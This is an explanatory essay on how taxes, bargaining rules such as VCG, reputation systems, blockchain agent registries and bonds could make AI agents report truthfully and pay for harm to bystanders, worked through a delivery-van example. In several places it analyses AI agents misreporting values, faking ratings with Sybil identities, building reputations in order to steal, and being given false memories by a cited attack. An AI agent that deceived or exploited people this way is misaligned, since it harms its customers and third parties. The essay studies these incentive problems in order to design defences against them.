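# Reputation, bonds, audits and liability as ways to make AI agents report truthfully and pay for third-party harm

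## Third-party harm and the problem of private information

AI agents are software systems, built on AI models, that act for someone else, for example by searching, buying or negotiating. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the company that builds or runs the agent is its provider. Two agents can make a deal that suits both principals but hurts someone who had no part in it, as when they arrange a delivery and the van's exhaust drifts into houses along the route. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction places on an outsider. A rule internalises an externality if it makes whoever causes it bear the cost.

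Every such rule depends on reports. Somebody has to state how much the exhaust bothers the people in the houses, what it would cost to avoid the houses, what kind of van came and which way it went. Most of those who could answer stand to gain or lose money depending on what they say. Markets and courts have long used reputation, bonds, audits and liability to keep people honest and make them pay for damage. Whether these can do the same for AI agents is an open question, and the difficulty starts with a problem in economics that is much older than AI.

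### Taxes and bargains

Suppose that a delivery agent plans routes for a courier firm. It can send a diesel van through a street of 20 households or take a detour that costs the firm an extra 6 units of money. Driving through the street causes each household harm worth 0.4 units, or 8 in total. The detour is efficient, meaning that it costs less than the harm it prevents. But an agent that counts only its principal's costs will send the van through the street, because the firm would pay for the detour and doesn't bear the harm to the households.

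The classic remedy, which the English economist Arthur Pigou gave in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is to tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. With a tax of 8 on driving through the street, the courier takes the detour, which costs 6. If the detour cost 9, the courier would pay the tax and drive through, which would also be the right result. This depends on the tax authority knowing that the harm is 8. If it guesses 5 and sets the tax there, the courier drives through, causing harm of 8 to save 6.

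A small version of Pigou's idea already exists for AI agents. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, has a feature called "pay-per-crawl" that lets site owners charge the agents that load their pages (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025, *The Coasean Singularity*). Site owners have two advantages over the households. They bear the cost of the traffic themselves, so they don't need anyone to report it, and they can block agents that don't pay.

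In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) treated harm as reciprocal. Protecting the households harms the courier, just as letting the van through harms the households. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) opens with the passage in which Coase writes, "We are dealing with a problem of a reciprocal nature," and uses the example of a paper mill on a river where townspeople also fish and kayak. Coase thought the useful question was which harm is more serious, and that the parties might settle it among themselves.

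If the law gives the households a right to clean air, the courier would have to pay at least 8 for their consent, so it takes the detour, which costs 6. If the law gives the courier a right to drive through, the households can together offer it 7 to stay away. The courier accepts because 7 more than covers the detour, and the households are still better off by 1. The van takes the detour in both cases, and the law decides only who pays. Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. It holds where bargaining costs nothing, but on a real street someone has to find the 20 households, talk to each of them, and write and enforce a contract, all for a gain of 2. For harms of this size, these transaction costs have usually prevented the deal.

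### The hope that agents will bargain for everyone

AI agents could make those costs very small. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their tastes in detail, down to a tolerance for loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and uses that knowledge to bargain with millions of other agents. One of his examples resembles the van case. The agent of a household with an asthmatic child broadcasts a high price for diesel traffic on its street. A truck's agent then decides whether to pay a "clean air fee" to the household and its neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

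Krier wants such payments to replace blunt rules. Residents of his old London neighbourhood got cars banned at certain hours; under his proposal, taxis could pay to drive through. Ten thousand residents affected by a factory could instantly form a coalition and set a single price for its emissions. He concedes that somebody still has to decide who starts with which right, and he thinks this should be settled by law and democratic choice, since a poor farmer may sell a right to pollute simply because he needs the cash. He also accepts that courts have to make the truck company pay if it refuses, and that some dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, should have no price at all. He proposes bargaining clubs and taxes on self-assessed prices to deal with residents who hold out for absurd sums.

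Shahidi and colleagues share much of the hope but pose it as a question in their full title. They think agents may perform the activities that make up transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, monitoring compliance) at very low cost. They also expect agents to make practical some market rules that were once attractive only in theory, because the rules required more information about people's preferences than people had time to give. But they note that since applying for a job came to take almost no effort, employers report getting several times as many applications and have trouble telling them apart.

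### Why cheap bargaining leaves the problem in place

Easy communication lets the households' agents send any number to the courier's agent at once, but it gives them no reason to send the true one. If the detour in the example cost 9 instead, the van should pass. If the households own the right to clean air, the courier can afford to pay each of them up to 0.45 for a harm of 0.4. But if every household's agent asks for 0.46, hoping for a little profit, the total comes to 9.2, the van takes the detour, and the parties lose a deal that was worth 1 to them.

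If the courier instead has the right to drive where it likes, the households have a reason to understate their harm rather than exaggerate it. The detour costs the courier 6, so the households must raise at least 6 among themselves, and each would rather let the others pay. If each agent reports that its principal values the detour at only 0.25, they raise 5 and the van drives through.

A loyal agent is, if anything, worse in this respect than a lazy one. Shahidi and colleagues expect that agents may hold back what they know about a customer to get a better price, and that they will haggle longer than people do because delay uses little besides computing time. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, draw on an old insight from bargaining theory that a principal often does best to send a negotiator who is less desperate for agreement than the principal is. A principal has limited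 control over a human negotiator's preferences, but could in theory set an AI agent's almost at will. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which everyone sends a stubborn agent and good deals fail, though they have not measured this risk.

Reports can also be wrong without any strategic intent. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people often cannot say what they want, and that agents can misread what people do say. Hadfield and Koh add that developers cannot be sure what a trained agent is optimising. So a household's agent may report 0.6 because its principal told it to, because it misunderstood, or because its training happened to reward asking for more.

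The van gives rise to three kinds of report, and they differ in what anyone could do to catch a lie.

Some reports concern private values, such as how much a household minds the fumes, or how much the detour costs the courier once late parcels and annoyed customers are counted. An inspector cannot check these, even afterwards. Other reports concern checkable facts, such as whether the van runs on diesel and how much it emits. The delivery agent might claim that the van is electric to avoid the fee, but a test of the van would show whether that is true. The remaining reports concern past actions. A courier could save 6 by promising to take the detour, driving through the street at dawn instead, and reporting that it went round. Only a record made at the time, by a camera or a tracking device, can show what it did.

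Information can move between these categories. A sensor on a lamp post makes part of the air quality checkable, and a doctor's letter may confirm the asthma. But only the household knows how much it would pay to be rid of the fumes, and economists have mostly studied this kind of private information.

### The VCG mechanism

Classical mechanism design studies allocation and payment rules under which truthful reports are each participant's best choice. Its best-known rule for private values is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after papers by William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973). VCG charges each participant an amount equal to the loss its report causes the others. Its use among AI agents is still mostly theoretical. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) sketches a payment scheme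 of this type for teams of agents and leaves it as future work.

Under VCG, each household on the street reports its harm and the courier reports the cost of the detour. The van takes the detour if the reported harms add up to more than the reported cost. Otherwise it drives through, and the courier pays the sum of the reported harms. If the van takes the detour, a household pays nothing if the other households' reports would have been enough to cause the detour anyway. Otherwise, household i pays c − H₋ᵢ, where c is the reported cost of the detour and H₋ᵢ is the total harm reported by the other households.

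A household does best by reporting its true harm because its own report never enters the calculation of its bill. Suppose the detour costs 7.8 and the other 19 households report 7.6 between them. The twentieth can then have the detour for 0.2. Its true harm is 0.4, so it wants the detour at that price, and reporting 0.4 secures it. Reporting more would not lower the price, and reporting less than 0.2 would lose the detour. The courier likewise faces a fixed price of 8 for driving through, and should pay it only if the detour really costs more.

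| Detour cost | Reported harms | Van | Each household pays | Courier pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 households at 0.4 | goes round | 0 | 0, plus the detour |
| 7.8 | 20 households at 0.4 | goes round | 0.2 | 0, plus the detour |
| 9 | 20 households at 0.4 | drives through | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 18 households at 0.4, 2 at 2.4 | goes round | 0 | 0, plus the detour |

The second row shows the first difficulty. Each of the 20 households pays 0.2 to be spared, so the operator collects 4, with no one to give it to. If the operator returns it in equal shares of 0.2, a household can enlarge its share by understating its harm. Suppose one household reports 0.3. The total reported harm is then 7.9, so the van still goes round, and that household's own charge stays at 0.2. Each of the other 19 now pays 0.3, which raises the amount collected to 5.9 and each household's share to 0.295. The household that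 understated its harm therefore gains 0.095.

Giving the money to the courier would also encourage false reports. A courier whose detour truly costs 6 could report 7.9. Each household would then pay 0.3, and the courier would collect 6, enough to cover the whole detour. To keep the reports honest, the operator has to burn the 4 or give it to someone whose reports don't affect the charges. Much the same is true of the 8 that the courier pays in the third row. It can't go to the households, even though they breathe the fumes, because any payment that rose with their reported harm would tempt them to exaggerate it.

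Collusion does more damage. When the detour costs 9 and would prevent harm of 8, driving through is efficient. A single household can send the van round by exaggerating its harm to 2.4, but it must then pay 9 − 7.6 = 1.4, far more than the 0.4 it saves. If two households agree to report 2.4 each, the reports total 12. Without either household's report, the total is still 9.6, which is more than 9, so neither household changed the decision on its own and neither pays anything. The courier spends 9 to prevent harm of 8.

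One household can do this alone. If it registers with the mechanism under two names and reports 2.4 under each, the other 19 households' 7.6 plus either false report makes 10, so once again nobody pays. Computer scientists use the term Sybil identities for several identities that one party secretly controls. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to become harder to detect as agents account for more online traffic. Starting a second software agent takes almost no effort, unlike registering a second house on a real street.

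### What no bargaining rule can do

VCG also relies on compulsion. The courier bears a cost of 7.8 in the second row of the table, and the households bear harm of 8 in the third, both without compensation. Coase and Krier had voluntary bargains in mind. VCG can be adapted so that nobody ends up worse off by taking part, but this is expensive. If the households have the right to clean air and the detour costs 9, the operator has to pay each household 9 − 7.6 = 1.4 when the van drives through, or 28 in total, to secure their consent and keep them honest. The courier still pays in only 8, so an outsider would have to provide the remaining 20 to support a deal worth 1.

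Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a cleverer rule cannot solve this problem, even with only two parties. In their model, a seller and a buyer negotiate over a single indivisible object, which could be one household's permission for the van to pass. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw. The draws are independent, and each has positive probability density throughout an interval. The two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal makes sense. Both parties are risk-neutral and can refuse to take part if they expect to lose. Under these conditions, no mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium makes the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it.

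The proof also covers mechanisms that don't ask for reports, including any bargaining game with offers, counter-offers, threats and delays. For any equilibrium of such a game, a mediator could ask both sides for their valuations in confidence and then make the moves they would have made. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. An honest mechanism can therefore achieve anything that bargaining can (economists call this the revelation principle), so if no honest mechanism is fully efficient, no bargaining game is either. The theorem applies even to agents that exchange a million offers a second, because they are still playing a bargaining game.

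Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the loss when both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible mechanism lets the trade happen only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. A simple game reaches this optimum. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, sellers ask for more than the object is worth to them unless they value it very highly, and buyers offer less than it is worth to them unless they value it very little. It follows that 7 out of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable trades, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains. For every worthwhile trade to happen, an outsider would have to pay in an average of 1/6 per encounter, which is as much as the entire expected gain from trading.

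So for two parties the result is a fairly minor problem, and it depends on certain conditions. If everyone knows that the courier's saving is larger than the harm could possibly be, the intervals do not overlap and a fixed price between them works perfectly. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the parties can still get at least half of the possible gains despite private information whenever the seller's median cost lies below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough or if wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Those conditions may hold for the sale of a house, but a fee of 0.4 for a passing van is too small for risk aversion or wealth to matter much, so the result's original assumptions look about right there.

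Repeated dealing may also help, because a party can learn from its counterpart's choices without asking it anything. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a party affected by a learning agent's actions. That party first tries out payments to see how the agent responds, then uses what it has learned to steer the agent. The average welfare loss shrinks towards zero over time, provided that the agent learns in a reasonably rational way. But the party that suffers the externality makes the offers in this model, so everyone affected takes part in the bargain. Helou also cites other work in which the agent misreports to mislead the learner.

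The street has 20 households, and private information is a bigger problem in larger groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. Under very mild further conditions, the probability of an efficient yes approaches zero as the group grows. They also construct an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

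The households that asked for 0.46 show why. Only the risk of killing the deal stops people from padding their claims. That risk is serious when two people bargain, but in a large group one person's claim hardly ever decides the outcome, so the restraint disappears while the temptation remains. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) describes how those who would gain from a change understate their gains, and those who would lose exaggerate their losses. It gives the example of leaseholders above a shared oil field, who do better if they run it as one unit. People in the United States generally agreed on this, yet as late as 1975, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully run this way.

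The assumption of independence may not hold, because neighbours breathe the same air. If one household suffers badly, the next one probably does too, so a mechanism could in principle use one report to test another. Lehrer and Neeman discuss earlier work, by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean among others, showing that even a slight correlation between people's information lets a designer carry out almost any decision rule by offering each person bets on what the others will report. But the designer must know exactly how each person's preferences correspond to their beliefs about everyone else.

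Lehrer and Neeman think this is unrealistic in large groups. They allow neighbours' information to be closely linked but require the mechanism to treat everyone anonymously. They find that the outcome still doesn't depend on what people want. Either nothing changes, or some people have to accept a change against their will. They acknowledge that some readers may think this result applies only to anonymous mechanisms. A platform that ran every household's agent might know enough about each household to do without anonymity. But it would then already know the households' true preferences, and the households would have lost the loyal representatives that made Krier's picture attractive.

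The theory leaves coercion open as a solution. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier mechanism, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, achieves efficient results without outside money and with honesty as an equilibrium, as long as nobody may refuse a deal in which they expect to lose. A city can impose such terms on the residents of a street, but agents that meet in an open market, under identities they can drop at will, cannot impose them on each other.

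### Two tests

Any other arrangement for pricing the van's fumes has to pass two tests. The first is whether the person or agent making a report does better by telling the truth, given the chance that a false report is discovered and the consequences if it is. An arrangement can pass this test for one kind of report and fail it for another. VCG gives a household acting alone good reason to report its harm honestly, but it fails when two households act together, and it does not help with reports of whether the van was diesel or which route it took.

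The other test is whether the arrangement covers third-party harm, so that the courier stands to lose more when it does more damage to people outside the deal. Even VCG covers only the harm to those who take part. If 10 of the 20 households have no agent, the reported harm is 4, so the courier pays 4 and drives through, although the detour would have cost it 6 and spared the street harm of 8. Honesty between the parties to a deal doesn't protect outsiders either, since a courier and its customer can be truthful with each other about the price, delivery time and route and still send the van down the street.

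## Reputation and persistent identity

A customer who sends a parcel can't watch the van, but can pick a different courier next time. If enough customers do so, a courier that cheats today loses years of future trade. Reputation works through this threat. Customers must be able to learn how a business behaved in the past and recognise it when they meet it again, but no tax authority or VCG operator is needed. When the business is a piece of software, recognising it is the harder of the two requirements.

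### The threat of lost business

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a price above cost can keep a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. A seller that only covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, but a seller that earns a margin on every sale loses its future margins. That seller keeps its promises as long as those margins are worth more than the saving from cheating once.

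Carl Shapiro explained in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) why competition does not eliminate such a margin. In his model, a new seller must supply good products at a loss until buyers learn to trust it, and the later margin is the normal return on that early loss. A good reputation is therefore an asset that the seller has invested in and can quickly destroy.

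The courier is tempted to claim falsely that the van took the detour. Suppose that an honest courier has 5 left in each period after paying for detours, and that money one period away is worth 0.9 times as much as money now. Its expected future trade, starting next period, is then worth 45 now. A false report saves the 6 that the detour costs. If discovery ends the business, lying is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 6/45, or about 13 per cent, and a customer who only sees the parcel arrive will rarely discover the lie. Reputation does not help with reports of private values, because nobody can check them.

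### Cheap names

The 45 is at risk only if the courier can't drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one. Such an identity reset removes most of the deterrent. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) studied what happens when resets are free. In their model, players meet repeatedly at random, each can gain by cheating the other, and anyone may take a new name at any time.

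Honest dealing survives even when cheats can return under new names, but established players have to treat newcomers badly for a while so that returning cheats go through it again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues" and prove that no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation. Every newcomer is treated this way, including those who have never cheated, because no one can tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick suggested that an authority could instead issue each person a single name for life, using encryption to keep the holder anonymous.

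### Service or theft

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for AI agents. It describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level is the agent's average rating, and maturity measures how much evidence supports that rating. A perfect score from three customers has the same level as a perfect score from three thousand, but much less maturity. Level and maturity together determine volume, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period. Volume is zero if either number is zero, and a rise in one number increases the effect of the other.

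In each period, the agent chooses between honest service and a one-time theft. With honest service it earns a fee, which is a fixed share of the volume, and it decides how much to spend on quality. Better quality improves later ratings but doesn't raise the current fee. With theft it keeps a larger share of the volume, pays a fixed reset cost and continues from a much poorer position. The agent compares

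- honest service: f·v − cost of quality + β × (value of carrying on with its reputation)
- theft: θ·v − κ + β × (value of starting again)

where v is the volume, f the fee, θ the share that the agent can steal, κ the reset cost and β the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the courier's case. (The full model also has a deposit that thieves forfeit, which is zero here.)

Suppose an agent has a volume of 100 per period, a fee of 5 per cent, a stealable share of 50 per cent, a reset cost of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. For simplicity, assume that quality costs nothing and that an honest agent's volume stays constant. Honesty earns 5 per period, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 in total. Theft earns 50 at once, minus the reset cost of 10, which represents all the fixed costs of misconduct and so is paid even if the new identity fails. If the new identity never wins any trade, theft is worth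 40, compared with 50 for honesty.

The new identity may well win trade, though. If the agent is back at full volume after n periods and stays honest from then on, it earns a further 50 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 10.3 for 15 periods and 9.3 for 16, so theft earns more than honesty if the agent can regain its trade within about 15 periods. The limit is the same for an agent that steals every time it recovers, but a quick recovery is worth much more to it. If it regains its trade in 5 periods each time, it makes 98, almost twice what it would earn by staying honest.

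With the same numbers, Friedman and Resnick's dues can be high enough to keep honest newcomers out of the market. To make theft unprofitable, customers have to withhold their trade from every newcomer for 16 periods. This cuts the starting value of an honest newcomer's business from 50 to 9.3, so it will not enter if setting up costs it 10, as it costs the thief. If an agent can steal only 40 per cent of the volume, nine periods are enough. The honest newcomer's business is then worth 19.4 at the start, so it enters.

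An agent with a better reputation has more to lose by stealing, but it also has more to steal. Gatta and colleagues find that when reputation changes very slowly, the stealable share, θ, determines which effect is larger. Temptation grows with reputation if θ is larger than f/(1 − β), meaning that stealing one unit of volume brings in more than the fee on that unit would bring in for ever. In the example, θ and f/(1 − β) are both 50 per cent, so honesty is worth 10 more than theft at any volume. If θ rises to 60 per cent, theft is worth more than honesty above a volume of 100, even if the new identity never earns anything.

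| Volume | Honesty | Theft, 50 per cent stealable | Theft, 60 per cent stealable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 400 | 200 | 190 | 230 |

The result depends a good deal on the agent's patience. With a discount factor of 0.99, honesty at a volume of 100 is worth 500, and stealing half the volume pays only if the trade returns within eight periods. Gatta and colleagues tie this factor to how often customers arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to be honest than one that makes a sale a month. They chose their simulation figures (a 6 per cent fee and a 70 per cent stealable share) to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a market.

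They also compare a thief that keeps its old name with a worse rating to one that has to start again from almost nothing. In most of their simulations, theft is attractive in fewer situations when the thief has to start again, because an old name keeps its maturity even after a bad review. A registry that only adds a low score to a thief's record therefore deters theft less than one that cancels the record. In both cases, they assume that a theft shows up in the ratings and that the ratings are genuine.

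### Ratings in an open registry

The largest test of that assumption so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly). It went live on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three of these blockchains up to 13 May.

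An agent's identity under ERC-8004 is a digital token that points to a file describing the agent's services. A separate registry holds the ratings. Each rating is a number of almost any size, with labels that the rater makes up. The contract bars an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but anyone else can, even if they have never paid or used the agent. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no such registry operating on the three ledgers.

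| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of suspect raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
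| Median cost of one false rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Proof of payment is optional, so some raters who didn't supply it might still have been real customers. Xiong and colleagues checked this on Base and found that only 6.2 per cent of raters had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there usually accept.

A single false rating can change an agent's average substantially. Among ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, one extra score of 100 lifts the median agent's average above 90. The registry's built-in average also doesn't guard against extreme values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. On Base, the median agent had received only $0.70 in payments, which is still 259 times the cost of the false rating.

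The count of suspect raters is less certain. Xiong and colleagues traced the first funder of each rater's account and flagged raters that shared one. A shared funder suggests Sybil identities but doesn't prove that one party controls them. Groups of linked accounts also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which supports the suspicion. Self-praise can't explain all the suspect ratings, because among agents that also had other ratings, the suspect ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

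A good record can also pass to a new owner, because an agent's ratings move with its token. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) tracks the first 10,000 agents, all of which joined within eight hours of the launch. They belonged to 394 accounts, and a single address wrote 645 of their 980 ratings. The tokens of 1,816 agents moved between accounts. Many of these transfers may be harmless, because some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users. But a thief could also buy a mature reputation this way instead of spending 15 periods building one.

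These figures are better evidence about the registry's rules than about reputation among agents with real customers, since most of the registered agents offer no service. The standard's designers expected other services to filter the ratings and track which raters are trustworthy, but Xiong and colleagues report that no system for judging raters exists yet. They recommend that the registry require evidence of a payment or task, replace the average with a median, limit the weight of raters who share a funder, and make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score. The number of identities keeps growing, and Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain-based agent markets had more than 550,000 by October 2026.

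### Whether the same agent stays behind the name

Better rules might produce genuine ratings, but Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that genuine ratings would not be enough. A reputation system helps customers predict how someone is likely to behave, and it punishes those who behave badly. For this to work, they say, the party with the reputation must keep the same identity and behave consistently over time. It must deal with others repeatedly, remember what happened, act where others can see it and suffer when its reputation is bad. New identities must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from seeing others punished. People meet these conditions more or less automatically because each has one lasting body that feels pain and can't be copied.

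An agent built on a language model consists of the model, its instructions, the tools it may use and a store of memories. The owner can quickly replace any of these while keeping the agent's name and ratings. Hu and colleagues describe how an owner might exploit this by earning good ratings with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one. An outsider might copy a trusted agent's behaviour, alter the copy and exploit its resemblance to the original. An agent can also complete thousands of small, honest jobs in a few hours to build up a record for one large theft. In the worked example, the 15 periods of recovery would then take very little time.

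Agents are also hard to punish. A model's parameters don't change while it works, so it doesn't learn from a bad review. If the operator adds a note to the agent's instructions saying that it has been punished, the agent may apologise and behave better, but only until someone removes the note. An agent can also misbehave without its owner intending it. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, with a success rate of 98.2 per cent.

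Reputation can still work when an agent doesn't mind being punished. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a bad reputation has to deter whoever collects the margin, and for most agents today that is a person or a company. A courier firm that loses 5 per period because its agent lies will repair or replace the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that this works where an operator can be found. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents in long chains, and to fail completely where an agent has no living principal. They point to agents on blockchains that already control their own money, but they don't measure how common these are.

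A more serious problem is that an owner can replace an agent's parts. Companies change their staff and suppliers too, and customers still trust the name because its owner wants to keep it valuable. But a customer might notice a new driver or a shabbier van, whereas a new AI model behind the same interface can be invisible. An owner who has decided to leave the market can cut quality and collect full fees until the agent's ratings fall, which amounts to a slower version of the theft in the model.

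### Names that are expensive to lose

Registration can close part of this gap if the registry records what an agent consists of as well as its name. Earlier proposals compared agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, with the operator's identity and a history of incidents attached. Hu and colleagues object that an aircraft stays the same machine unless someone rebuilds it, and a rebuilt aircraft needs a new certificate. They suggest tying the identifier cryptographically to the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new assessment and resets the agent's reputation. They admit it is unclear how small a change should count. If every correction to the instructions reset the reputation, owners would stop making corrections, but a rule that ignored small changes would encourage harmful changes small enough to avoid reassessment.

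Another approach is to verify the principal's identity. Gatta and colleagues note that conventional platforms can ask for business credentials or a verified means of payment, keep old records and exclude offenders. In the worked example, if a second identity cost more than 45, theft would be unprofitable even if trade resumed in the next period. An entry fee of 45 would have the same effect on thieves, but honest newcomers would also have to pay it, out of a business worth 50. Verification avoids this by making only the second identity expensive, much like Friedman and Resnick's single name for life. The drawback is that somebody has to run the checks and can turn people away, which open registries are designed to avoid. A determined cheat can also still borrow a relative's name or set up another company.

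The reputation could also belong to the provider. Suppose a provider runs 50 agents like the one in the example. If customers blame the provider, and not only the agent that cheated them, each theft of 50 puts 2,500 of business at risk instead of 50. A shared reputation should work well against small, frequent lies, such as false reports about a van's route, and it gives the provider a reason to stop principals from using its agents to cheat. It does much less against a provider that plans to rob everyone at once. That provider would take 2,500 and pay 10 to start again, so honesty would be worth only 10 more than cheating, as it was for the single agent.

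AgentValve, a protocol designed by Zhang and colleagues, limits losses. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005), cited by Hu and colleagues, proved that no useful reputation formula that treats all participants alike can be safe from Sybil identities. The proof doesn't cover AgentValve, which treats a seller differently depending on how each buyer is connected to it. The protocol stores trust as a network of links, each with a limit on how much one agent will risk on another. A buyer can pay a stranger only if chains of links with enough free capacity connect them.

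The payment ties up that capacity. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity is freed and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller, with capacity equal to the payment. If the buyer complains, the capacity along the chain is permanently lost. A cheat may create thousands of identities that vouch for one another, but honest buyers can pay them only through links from honest agents. With two such links of capacity 10 each, honest buyers can lose at most 20. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the possible losses stayed within the limit. Malicious buyers could try to destroy honest sellers' capacity with false complaints, but they must first buy from honest sellers, and the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what they spend.

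A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link of the same value from one of a few agents that the protocol assumes to be honest. A seller that pays 10 and immediately steals 10 gains nothing. An honest newcomer must also pay the 10, so the fee is a cash version of Friedman and Resnick's dues. A dishonest seller can still profit by doing honest work first. After one honest job for 10, it has links worth 20, and the more buyers it satisfies, the more it can eventually steal. AgentValve therefore limits the damage a dishonest seller can do, but doesn't ensure that honesty is more profitable than cheating. It is also expensive for small sums, since approving a typical payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21, and the median agent on Base had taken in only $0.70 in total.

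### Ratings and the people on the street

With genuine ratings and names that are expensive to replace, reputation can pass the first test for reports that customers can check. The second test, about the 20 households, is harder to pass because the parcel's recipient rates the delivery and the households don't. The recipient may even rate a harmful delivery higher, since a van that cuts through the street arrives sooner than one that goes round.

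In the model of Gatta and colleagues, better service leads to better ratings, which bring in more volume. Suppose faster deliveries earn the courier an extra 1 per period in fees. At a discount factor of 0.9, these extra fees have a present value of 10, on top of the 6 the courier saves each time it skips the detour. A courier with no reputation to build would have only the 6 as a reason to drive through.

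Some fixes to rating systems would prevent the households from leaving ratings. At present they could rate the courier's agent on ERC-8004, because almost anyone can rate anything there. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require evidence of a payment or a task, which is good evidence that a rater dealt with the agent. This would exclude many false raters, but it would also exclude all of the households, because they were not part of the deal and have no receipt. AgentValve would exclude them too, because it accepts feedback only from the buyer and the seller.

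The households would need some other way to show that the van affected them. Proof of address could show that a household lives on the street and limit it to one complaint per trip, so that nobody could complain under 20 names. A camera or an air sensor could show that a diesel van went past. The households would also need to know whom to complain about. They see only a number plate, so somebody would have to link the van to the registry entry of the agent that planned its route. This would work only if the courier could not assign its dirtiest trips to a new identity.

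Even then, the households might not complain honestly. A household loses nothing by complaining, so it could object to vans that did no harm, or offer to keep quiet for a fee. A rival courier might pay for complaints. It would be safer to accept only complaints about checkable facts, such as the time and the type of van, and to let someone else estimate the harm, although this would leave out how much each household minds.

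A complaint also has no effect unless the courier loses business because of it. Customers would have to turn down a cheap, fast courier for the sake of strangers on another street. Some people would, but a loyal shopping agent whose principal has never mentioned the subject has no reason to. The loss of business would also have to be the right size. For the courier to bear the harm of 8, each trip down the street would have to reduce its fees by 0.8 in every period from then on, which at a fee of 5 per cent means losing 16 of its 100 units of volume. A weaker or stronger reaction would work like a tax set too low or too high.

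A platform could adjust the courier's ranking until the courier's loss was 8. But it would need to know which van drove down the street, who sent it and how much harm it did, and with that knowledge it could charge the courier 8 directly.

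## Bonds, escrow and staked guarantees

A platform that knew what the van had done could bill the courier for 8, but the courier might already have closed its account and started again under another name. A bond avoids this problem because the courier makes a deposit before the van sets off and gets it back if its report proves true.

### From deposit to forfeiture

Suppose electric vans may use the street for free, while diesel vans must take the detour or pay 8. The courier's agent reports that its van is electric and deposits a bond. The rules define a false statement about the engine as a breach and give others a set period to dispute the claim. An inspector might stop the van, or a sensor might detect diesel fumes. A person or program appointed in advance then weighs the evidence and either returns the bond or orders it forfeited.

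Escrow works similarly, except that the third party holds the client's payment. Gatta and colleagues describe a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, in which a client funds a task, an agent submits its work, and an evaluator (a person or AI model that judges the work) either releases the payment or refunds it. A dishonest agent loses only its fee, and any refund goes to the client, not to bystanders harmed by the agent.

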